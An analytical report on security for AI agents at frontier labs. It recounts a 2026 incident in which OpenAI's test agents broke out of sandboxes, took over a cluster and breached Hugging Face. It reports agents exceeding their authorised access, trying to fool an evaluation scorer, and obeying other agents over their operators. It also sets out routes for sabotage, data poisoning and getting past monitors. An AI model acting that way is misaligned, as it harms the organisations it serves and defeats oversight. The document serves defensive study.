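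The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, recorded in a register, and want systems to refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Credentials should expire when the job ends. Systems should check permission at every request, since an attacker can exploit an approval that was correct when the agent started but is now out of date. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges or write to their own logs. Designers, rather than the agent, should decide when a risky action needs a person's approval.

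These measures would have limited the damage in most of the cases above. But the agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Frontier AI projects already use them for risky and sensitive work, such as repairing training clusters.

The Frontier Model Forum is less restrictive. It recommends giving each agent access to only the actions and resources it needs. It also describes controls that grant one-time access to sensitive information, and directories of vetted tools with a sandbox for testing other tools. The Forum acknowledges that how well such controls work depends on how carefully people implement them.

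Both documents rely on least privilege, the principle that an account should have only the permissions its task requires. This is easy to apply to a program that does the same thing every night, but an agent's task can require permissions that nobody could have listed at the start. For example, an agent investigating a crashed training job might use the job's log to trace the crash to a damaged file from another team's job. It would then need access to that team's records, and perhaps permission to change a software environment that both teams use.

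The project could grant the agent everything it might need, which violates least privilege, or let it request access as it works. In the second case, a person or a model has to review each request. A person may be asleep, or may have seen so many requests that day that they approve the next one without reading it. A model can answer immediately, but the agent's reason for the request may come from text that an attacker planted in the log. The Forum lists this adjustable access as an open research question. It adds that common identity standards, including OAuth, are designed for predictable software acting for a single person or machine, whereas an agent may pass work to several other agents.

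A project that lets the agent read widely and requires approval only for repairs would first need to remove working keys from its code and logs. Otherwise, the agent may find a key that lets it make changes without approval.

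## What agents reached inside OpenAI's research systems in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents took over a computing cluster inside OpenAI, using software flaws and credentials they found. The agents were OpenAI's own models, taking a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and they broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face while trying to pass it. No outside attacker steered them, but laboratories publish very little about their internal research networks, so the incident is some of the best public evidence on how far an agent could get if an outsider hijacked it.

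### The test and the models

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to find a vulnerability in a piece of software and exploit it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get. The agents rarely gave up, and many started looking for a way around the task.

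METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a contractor from Redwood Research, examined the days around the attack on Hugging Face. It identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged information without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the effort was pointless because the company's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to evade.

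### A shared credential and a trusted cache

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. OpenAI let them fetch the software packages they needed from Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. By design, many research workloads shared a credential for it. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages, so a flaw in it could give any of those workloads a way out. Agents had found such a flaw by 26 May.

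A month later they exploited another flaw, which let them use the shared credential to gain administrator rights. They then created administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service.

OpenAI calls this a "reader" credential in its report, but agents could also use it to save files on the service without exploiting any flaw. Fetching packages shouldn't require that much access. Tighter permissions and a separate credential for each workload would have helped, although the same flaw in the service that enforces those permissions could presumably have upgraded any of those credentials too.

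On 9 July the agents began attacking Artifactory's store of container images in order to run commands on the machine they had been assigned to break into. An image is a packaged software environment that a machine loads before running a job. The agents got Artifactory to save an image they controlled under the name of a trusted one, so a job that requested the trusted image could have received theirs. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the agents' image.

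A saboteur with the same access could do much more harm by replacing an image used for training. The training jobs would then run altered software under a name that staff trusted. OpenAI's report doesn't say how many other jobs relied on this cache. Cline had a similar weakness because its triage agent could write to a cache that the publishing job relied on.

### Control of a cluster

On 19 July, one group of agents used a recently published flaw in Linux to break out of a container and take full control of its host machine. In a separate test run that day, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that required no login. They used it to make themselves administrators of Artifactory again, and then became administrators of the cluster.

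Agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's timeline records that the agents had taken build-pipeline tokens from files on a compromised machine and used cloud credentials to reach the secrets.

The cluster supported the virtual machines that OpenAI's research agents work in. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data, and it doesn't report that agents took model weights from its systems or altered a training run. An administrator of such a cluster could still cause delay by stopping jobs or changing what they run. The secrets might have given agents further access, but the report lists only a few of the systems the secrets opened.

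At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository and triggered its build pipeline, though nobody merged or released the change. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, which many AI projects download.

The evidence for the cluster takeover is weaker than the evidence for the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood examined only 7–13 July, so the public account of 19 July is OpenAI's own. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had hired it.

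### Seven weeks of warnings

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access | The warning didn't lead to containment |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
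| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by unknown AI agents | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of identities linked to Artifactory | Responders began stopping the test that day |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, blocked the test and cut network access |

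The June decision probably did the most harm. Responders knew that agents were using Artifactory to move around the network, but the activity may have seemed less alarming because they also knew the agents were taking a hacking test. If a saboteur hijacked an agent during such a test, responders might be less alarmed by its activity for the same reason.

OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, which may have slowed the response. The 19 July alert arrived at 12:03 UTC. The agents had read the 956 secrets by 14:43, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Early the next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

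Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion into its systems. It uses language models to sort security alerts, and several signals together pointed to a compromise, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By 16 July it had closed the flaws the agents used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the affected credentials, but it still didn't know whose model was responsible. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs because these contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

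OpenAI learned of the connection almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found. By OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes the credentials as already revoked. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

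### Repairs

After the July crash, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. It also limited the requests agents could make to Artifactory. Agents still got back on the internet within two days of the service's return, and by 13 July they had exploited another flaw in it to regain administrator rights.

In its later repairs, OpenAI assumed that individual protections would fail. It removed Artifactory from this research environment and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. At first it denied all outgoing network access. Its longer-term design allows connections only to approved destinations and enforces the limits at two independent layers, so that a compromised workload can't simply change its own restrictions. OpenAI is also using its own models to search for flaws. When it first disclosed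 the incident, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that strict controls slowed research.

OpenAI also changed its rules for stopping a test. Monitors that read the models' reasoning now cover all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When a monitor raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule in June might have stopped ExploitGym three weeks before the agents took over the cluster. By late August, some research was resuming under the new controls, and other work was waiting for further upgrades.

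### If an outsider had hijacked one of these agents

The ExploitGym agents started with only a sandbox and a credential for fetching packages. An agent that maintains a training cluster might already be allowed to change settings on live machines, so an outsider who hijacked it could do serious damage without finding a new security flaw.

In other ways the incident makes the danger look greater than it is. These models were unusually capable and persistent, their assigned task was to break into software, and hundreds of them pooled their discoveries. An attacker who hijacks a coding agent by planting instructions in a document controls only one agent, which probably has a different job and less time. The planted instructions would have to make it start hacking and keep it hacking until the attack was complete.

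Some agents accepted instructions from other agents during the incident. One had paused because it doubted that it should attack real infrastructure, but continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by others, and it is training them to reject unauthorised instructions. This is the closest evidence that an outsider could have started the incident, but it doesn't show that one could. A hijacked agent might be able to recruit others, but this remains untested because nobody planted a message to hijack an agent during the incident.

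The agents also created two openings that an outside attacker could have used, which shows that agents can enlarge a project's attack surface without anyone hijacking them. They stored tools and stolen credentials in an outside account that they had entered with a publicly leaked login. Anyone else who found that login might have been able to read or replace the account's contents, including the image that the agents fed into OpenAI's cache. On 19 July, agents set up connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reports no sign that an outsider used either opening.

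OpenAI's main reply is that the agents lacked the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, adding the standing instructions and software from its Codex product cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. Its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they are executed, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

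OpenAI ran all of these tests after the incident, with a monitor it had improved using what it learned from the investigation. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on-call staff did not do so in June. The reply still has some merit, because even before the incident OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents. A hijacked coding agent would therefore probably have met more resistance than the agents in ExploitGym did. The recorded runs can't show how well the monitor would do against an attacker who had prepared for it, because no such monitor was running during them, so the agents had no need to evade one.

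## How a hijacked agent compares with a human insider

An insider can harm an organisation, even unintentionally, because they have legitimate access to it and know how it works. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2012 US government definition that covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so an employee who falls for a trick counts. The paper also cites CISA guidance that treats "special understanding" of an organisation as a form of access.

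A hijacked agent fits these definitions, except that most of the official texts assume the insider is a person. The Frontier Model Forum already describes agents inside an organisation as potential insider threats. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI laboratories, calls misaligned or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat". The draft doesn't yet include measures specific to misaligned AI, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues expect defences against hostile states to cover much of the same ground.

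Hijacked agents differ from people in ways that should change how a project defends itself. Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff, which is too strong for hijacked agents.

### Three cases that need different defences

An outsider can hijack an agent by controlling what it reads. An agent can also pursue an aim that nobody gave it, the case that most concerns Pistillo and colleagues. In a third case, the insider is an employee who deliberately uses an agent as a tool to do harm.

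A hijacked model may behave well until it reads the hostile text, so tests before deployment can miss the problem, and the best evidence is in what the agent read. If the model itself has a harmful aim, there may be no hostile text to find, and every copy may have the same aim. When an employee misuses an agent, the instruction comes from a legitimate account, so a filter for outside text won't stop it, but background checks and suspicious colleagues might.

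Pistillo and colleagues want rules on which behaviour should disqualify a model from access. Disqualification makes sense for a model with harmful aims. It may achieve little when a document has hijacked the model, because the replacement model could read the same document and obey it too.

Poisoned training data falls between these cases, since an outsider chose the behaviour but the model now carries it in its weights.

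A hijacked agent is most like an employee who has fallen for a trick. But the employee usually makes one mistake, such as opening a bad attachment, while the agent may carry out a whole series of steps for the outsider, as a recruited spy would. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares human and AI insiders on characteristics that include intent and outside influence. It describes the most dangerous human insiders as those whom a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs. An outsider can also direct a hijacked agent, without the agent having any disloyalty that a security team could detect.

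### Recruiting a person and steering an agent

Foreign intelligence services recruit insiders through bribery, extortion or seduction, or get their own candidate hired. This can take months, and the target may report the approach. Text meant to hijack an agent takes few resources to write and can be anonymous, and the attacker can test it first on a public model.

But recruiting people still works. Experts consulted for the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) rated human intelligence, meaning getting information from people, as the most serious threat to a laboratory's research ideas, and as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Much of that risk comes from employees who talk too freely, and persuading someone to wreck a colleague's training run is presumably much harder.

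An intelligence service has to recruit human insiders one at a time, and each recruit might expose the others. A single malicious text can hijack many copies of a model, although copies that misbehave at the same time are easier to notice.

Agents also change faster than people. The Task Force's draft would have a project repeat background checks every 18 months for staff in the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for those in the most sensitive. These checks can catch someone whose loyalties shift slowly, but an agent's behaviour can change with the next document it reads, so the project has to check the agent's inputs and actions as it works. Under the draft, outside data must stay in an isolated area until it passes screening, and people review anything the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available measures are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries".

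A human insider can stay in place much longer than a hijacked agent. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed secrets to Moscow over two decades. An outsider usually loses control of an agent when the session ends, unless they have planted something in its memory, its instruction files or the model's weights. Chu describes a document that corrupts an agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later. MINJA, an attack in the same survey, planted false memories 98.2% of the time using only queries to the agent. That figure covers only the planting, and the memory still has to influence a later task.

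A human insider can also keep a goal in mind for months and change the plan when something blocks it. An attacker who writes a hostile document often can't see what the agent did with it.

A human insider also has the advantage of knowing the project, such as which training run matters, which reviewer is careless and where the backups may be. An agent can read a codebase in minutes, but the outsider trying to hijack it has to write the malicious text without having seen the project, or leave the important choices to the agent. An informant could solve this problem. Even a junior employee with no access to training systems could tell a foreign intelligence service which documents the agents read and which settings look normal. A hijacked agent is probably more dangerous with an informant's help than alone, and the informant would have to do much less than a saboteur.

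Vetting helps less with agents than with people. The Task Force's draft has five sensitivity levels for staff. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and for the top two levels the project also interviews the applicant and their references. Martin and Mercer find no direct equivalent for an AI system, though a project can examine the model's training data and test its honesty. It can repeat the honesty tests thousands of times, which no employee would tolerate, but the tests cover only the situations the testers thought of.

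Vetting people has limits too. Most known human insiders turned after they joined, and the Task Force doubts that private companies can vet staff well enough against the strongest states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the US government share unclassified intelligence on how foreign states target laboratory staff. The government could usefully share the hostile texts it finds as well.

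The threat of prison may deter an employee but does not deter an agent. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring the outsider instead, by convincing foreign intelligence services that attempts to manipulate an AI system will fail and become public. This would be difficult if the attack came from an anonymous web page, because a state could deny writing it. The agent's records may contain only the text that hijacked it, whereas a captured spy can name a handler.

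### What a project can do with an agent but not with an employee

A foreign intelligence service can approach an employee at a conference, through a relative or over a debt, and the employer may never hear of it. An agent has no private life, so everything that reaches it comes through systems that the project can record. However, the project loses one kind of warning with an agent. The Task Force's draft reproduces US government guidance which notes that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as resentment or conflicts with colleagues, and an agent gives no such signs.

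Full logs can show what an agent did and what it read beforehand. If staff find a hostile text, they can search every past session for it, list the agents that read it and check what each did next. This works only if the project keeps the inputs as well as the commands, and stores the logs where agents can't change them.

Staff can also rerun an agent's saved session with and without the suspicious passage, which they can't do with a person. If the harmful action appears only with the passage, the passage probably caused it. Staff would need the original model version and files, and they would need to run the session several times each way because a model doesn't always respond the same way.

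An agent can work with access to one folder for one hour, a restriction that would make most employees' jobs impossible. But Martin and Mercer warn that access tends to accumulate because organisations forget to cancel old permissions. An AI system might also persuade a manager that it needs more access. Many organisations already struggle to limit service accounts to the access they need.

Stopping an agent and revoking its keys can take seconds and needs no disciplinary hearing. Deciding to do so may take much longer, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026.

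The Task Force's draft requires two authorised people to approve critical operations on protected models. This familiar safeguard against insiders needs some adjustment for agents. Two copies of one model are a poor substitute for two people because the same text might steer both. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other, much as colleagues do. A project could still require a person to approve the most damaging actions.

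### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a system can probably stop. The standard for the top level is weaker, since a system need only plausibly stop most operations by that level's attackers.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
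| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million. Insiders have fewer resources but more access |
| 4 | Leading state services, in standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

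RAND groups insiders with criminals because defending against them takes a similar investment. But a state that hijacks an agent would have an insider's access as well as the resources of a level 4 or 5 attacker. A project at level 3 shouldn't assume it can withstand this. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at roughly level 3, which is an informal estimate, not an audit finding.

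The levels also barely cover sabotage, because RAND considered only the theft of model weights. It left out training data poisoning and prompt injection that doesn't lead to code execution. A project could protect its weights very well and still let an agent corrupt its experiments. Later work is broader. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would also protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage, and the Task Force's draft also covers the integrity and availability of models and research.

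Under that draft, model weights stay in isolated enclaves that run only tested and signed code. AI agents run experiments outside the enclaves, on confined machines where code can run without full human review. This should make it hard for a hijacked research agent to alter a training run directly. The agent could still falsify an experiment, which might lead staff to change the training run themselves.

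### What each kind of sabotage would take

Nobody has published measurements of these attacks at a frontier project, so the table gives estimates based on how the systems work. It lists the easiest attacks first.

| Action | Access the agent needs | Time under the outsider's control | Visibility | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Permission to delete, including from backups if the damage is to last | Minutes | Loud | Hours or days if the backups survive |
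| Leaking keys | A readable key and a way to send it out | Minutes | Quiet until someone uses the key | Quick once staff notice |
| Slowing training runs | Permission to change settings or stop jobs | Minutes for one change, weeks for repeated trouble | Looks like ordinary faults | Quick once staff find the cause, but the time is lost |
| Altering evaluation results | Permission to change scoring code or records | One session, or longer if several tests must agree | Quiet unless someone repeats the test | Run the evaluations again |
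| Planting a lasting flaw in a model | Permission to change training data or code | One session at best, but probably several | Quiet, perhaps until after release | Retraining, which may take months |

Deletion needs little skill, and a hijacked agent could do it about as well as a disgruntled engineer.

An outsider who controls an agent only briefly may gain the most by having it leak a key. The outsider can then act without the agent for as long as the key works. The key is much less useful if it works only inside an isolated network.

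Slowing a training run takes more judgement. If changing one setting reduced the cluster's speed by 5%, a 90-day run would take about 95 days. Engineers who compare the speed with earlier runs might notice the drop, but they could easily blame the hardware. To cause a longer delay, the outsider would have to keep adding faults as staff fixed the old ones, and each fault would give staff another chance to find the cause.

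To escape notice, false evaluation results have to agree with other tests and with what researchers see when they use the model. A small change to the scoring code might last for months even if the attacker no longer controls the agent. A second team could expose the change by repeating the test with its own scoring code, but the project might have released the model by then.

A lasting flaw in the model is the hardest kind of damage to cause and to repair. As few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a crude backdoor in small test models, so a hijacked agent that prepares training data might be able to add them in one session. But the outsider controlling the agent would first have to design a flaw that survives filtering and later training, probably without being able to test it on the project's own model. A human insider could watch the results for months, adjust the flaw and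 explain away a suspicious change when a reviewer asked about it.

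## Evidence on what AI defences remove

AI can also find and close the openings that a saboteur needs. To remove a software flaw, defenders have to find and confirm it, write and test a fix, and install the fix on every machine that runs the software. If an attacker gets in, they have to detect the intrusion and contain the damage. AI has made finding flaws much faster. There is less evidence on whether it speeds up the later steps, and attackers can use a flaw until the fix is installed.

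### A contest with planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws remain in ordinary software, so counting the flaws a tool finds doesn't show how many it missed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, addressed this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java. Teams built systems that had to find and patch the flaws without human help. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the scoring rewarded finding a flaw, proving it existed and patching it correctly, with extra credit for speed and accuracy.

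In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), seven systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA reports this as 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Those percentages are based on 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70, which lowers the results to 77% and 61%. The average patch took 45 minutes, and each successful task cost about $152.

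Trail of Bits' entry alone did much less. It found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19, according to NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*.

ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 6 in C and 12 in Java. They produced patches for 11 of these, all in Java. The lack of C patches matters for AI projects because much of the low-level software that a training cluster runs on, including the Linux kernel, is in C. DARPA then paid finalists to use their systems on important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

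### Google's and OpenAI's agents

Google's Big Sleep had found dozens of unknown flaws in open-source projects by August 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced that October, writes repairs and checks them with program-analysis tools and a second model that criticises the change. The company said CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that Google's researchers reviewed each one before submitting it.

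OpenAI announced its security agent, Aardvark, in the same month. It reads a repository, tries to trigger suspected flaws in a sandbox and proposes patches. OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test repositories. Both figures come from the developers themselves and are now a year old.

In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel for flaws. Over ten days the model found 2,300 candidates, reproduced 1,700 of them and wrote 948 working exploits, at a computing cost of about $1.2 million, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Each exploit turns limited access to a machine into full control, and agents escaped a container at OpenAI in July the same way. A working exploit is much better confirmation of a flaw than a model's opinion that code looks unsafe.

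OpenAI says it is reporting the flaws and submitting patches, starting with the most critical. But while the scan was running, other contributors patched more than 100 other flaws of the same kind, so many may remain. A foreign intelligence service with a comparable model could easily afford the same search, at roughly $1,300 per exploit.

The July incident led to some repairs. According to Willison (2026), the release notes for version 7.161.15 of Artifactory, the package service that OpenAI's agents broke into, credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight vulnerabilities. Other organisations that use Artifactory can now close them too. But the agents had found their first way through Artifactory by 26 May, about two months before this release, so OpenAI's own network was exposed for most of that time.

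### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the largest public effort of this kind, began in April 2026. It gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the model's findings, judge how serious they are and write reports for the people who maintain each project. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked findings instead.

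Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work. They also include findings from other Claude models.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 went directly from Anthropic and may include false alarms |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
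| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, of which 97 had patches, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Since then maintainers have patched about 23 a week. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remain, even if Anthropic reported no new ones. This estimate is rough, because Anthropic may miss some patches and maintainers may decide that some reports don't need one.

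Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. By the time that figure was published in May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws Anthropic had reported. The average covers only completed patches, so the typical wait is probably longer. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The percentage therefore measures how often the model was right about the code, and is weak evidence of how many useful repairs will follow.

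### Outside checks and maintainers' accounts

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has audited Anthropic's public ledger of findings several times. In November he counted 217 findings marked as fixed, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. He also found that the ledger's 7,349 entries included 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic for comment but had received no response when it published *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

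Claude also overstates how serious its findings are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. In 18 other cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, says Anthropic hasn't released enough detail for outsiders to check its claims, and disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

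The most detailed account from a maintainer is *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 reports of suspected vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg writes that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

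By this count, 91% of the reports identified something worth fixing, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. curl had raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. A model can be right about the code most of the time and still send volunteers mostly minor work. Some of the proposed patches were almost right, but people usually had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. He said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

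Organisations that repair their own software have done better. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Business customers of Claude Security, a product that scans code and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

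A frontier AI project can assign engineers and agents to repair its own training code overnight, but it also depends on hundreds of open-source libraries that other people maintain. It could patch its private copies of those libraries without waiting for the maintainers, but it would then have to keep those patches working as the public versions changed.

New funding may help the volunteers. In August 2026, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, to pay for patching, automating patching, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack, according to TNW (2026). More credits won't remove the bottleneck of human approval, because a person still has to approve every patch that comes out of Anthropic's scans.

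### Repairs that haven't arrived yet

A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and it can help attackers break into the rest, since anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. In October 2026 kernel developers fixed a Linux flaw, reported by an Anthropic researcher, that let attackers take over some servers without logging in. At the end of the month Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their systems as vulnerable. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the networking feature the exploit used, and saw scanning that seemed to be looking for them.

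Google's security researchers identified at least one operation in which AI turns a newly released patch into a working attack with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). In the same month Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, began offering paying customers security patches that AI agents had written and its own engineers had not finished reviewing. Customers get these patches sooner but have to test them themselves.

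The volume of repairs is a problem because administrators have to test updates before installing them, as a bad one can stop a server. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in its November 2026 release and more than 5,100 over the year to that point, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's column of 13 November. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes an April update from Microsoft that put some servers at risk of restarting repeatedly. Restarts like these on a training cluster would cause the same delay a saboteur wants.

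Some fixes also fail. The share of open-source fixes on GitHub that a later advisory reported as incomplete or open to bypass rose about eightfold in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026). Part of the rise may come from more people checking, since fixes for flaws that attract attention are reported as broken more often. An incomplete fix may be worse than it looks, because it also shows an attacker how the defender misunderstood the flaw.

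Attackers use only a small fraction of discovered flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck traced 1,061 published vulnerabilities to discovery with AI and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). So patching a thousand such flaws might remove only about a dozen that attackers would have used. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws isn't growing from year to year, even though far more are reported.

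However, among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers exploited about 23% of these flaws on or before the day of disclosure, when installing patches faster would not have helped.

These statistics mostly describe attacks that someone noticed, often because they hit many organisations. A state that wanted to sabotage one AI laboratory could save an unknown flaw for it, and that flaw might never appear in the data. In a recent case, a suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages virtual machines, for more than two months before a fix existed.

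Using AI to find flaws could do the most good against hoarded ones like this. The developers of the remote-login software OpenSSH have seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently. If defenders and attackers tend to find the same flaws, each fix is more likely to remove one that an attacker was saving. The developers have responded by releasing fixes more often, since an attacker might find the same flaw while a fix waits for the next scheduled release.

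### Noticing an intruder

The evidence on AI-based intrusion detection is mostly anecdotal. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents in July partly by using language models to sort security alerts. We can't tell from either example how many other intrusions the same systems would miss.

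Monitoring agents is hard partly because nearly everything they do is harmless. Suppose agents take a billion actions in a month, and 1,000 are hostile. A monitor that catches 99% of the hostile actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 50,000 would raise about 21,000 alarms, of which fewer than 5% would be genuine. These numbers are invented, but the scale is close to that of Anthropic's monitor. A second model could sort the alarms before a person sees them.

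Once an alarm goes off, software could suspend an agent without the hours of delay that OpenAI had in July. But a saboteur who can make a harmless agent look dangerous could get automatic defences to stop its work, and enough false alarms would delay a training run. A project might let the software suspend a single research agent immediately but require it to ask a person before stopping a large run.

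### When the defender is an agent

This discovery and patching doesn't remove prompt injection when an agent's job is to act on strangers' text. Developers can train the model to resist injection, but the training can have the opposite effect. Help Net Security reports that when researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities retrained agents on larger collections of injection attacks, the agents became easier to hijack in three of four tests. Automated attackers may keep finding the same injection in slightly different words, so a larger collection doesn't necessarily teach the agent about more kinds of attack.

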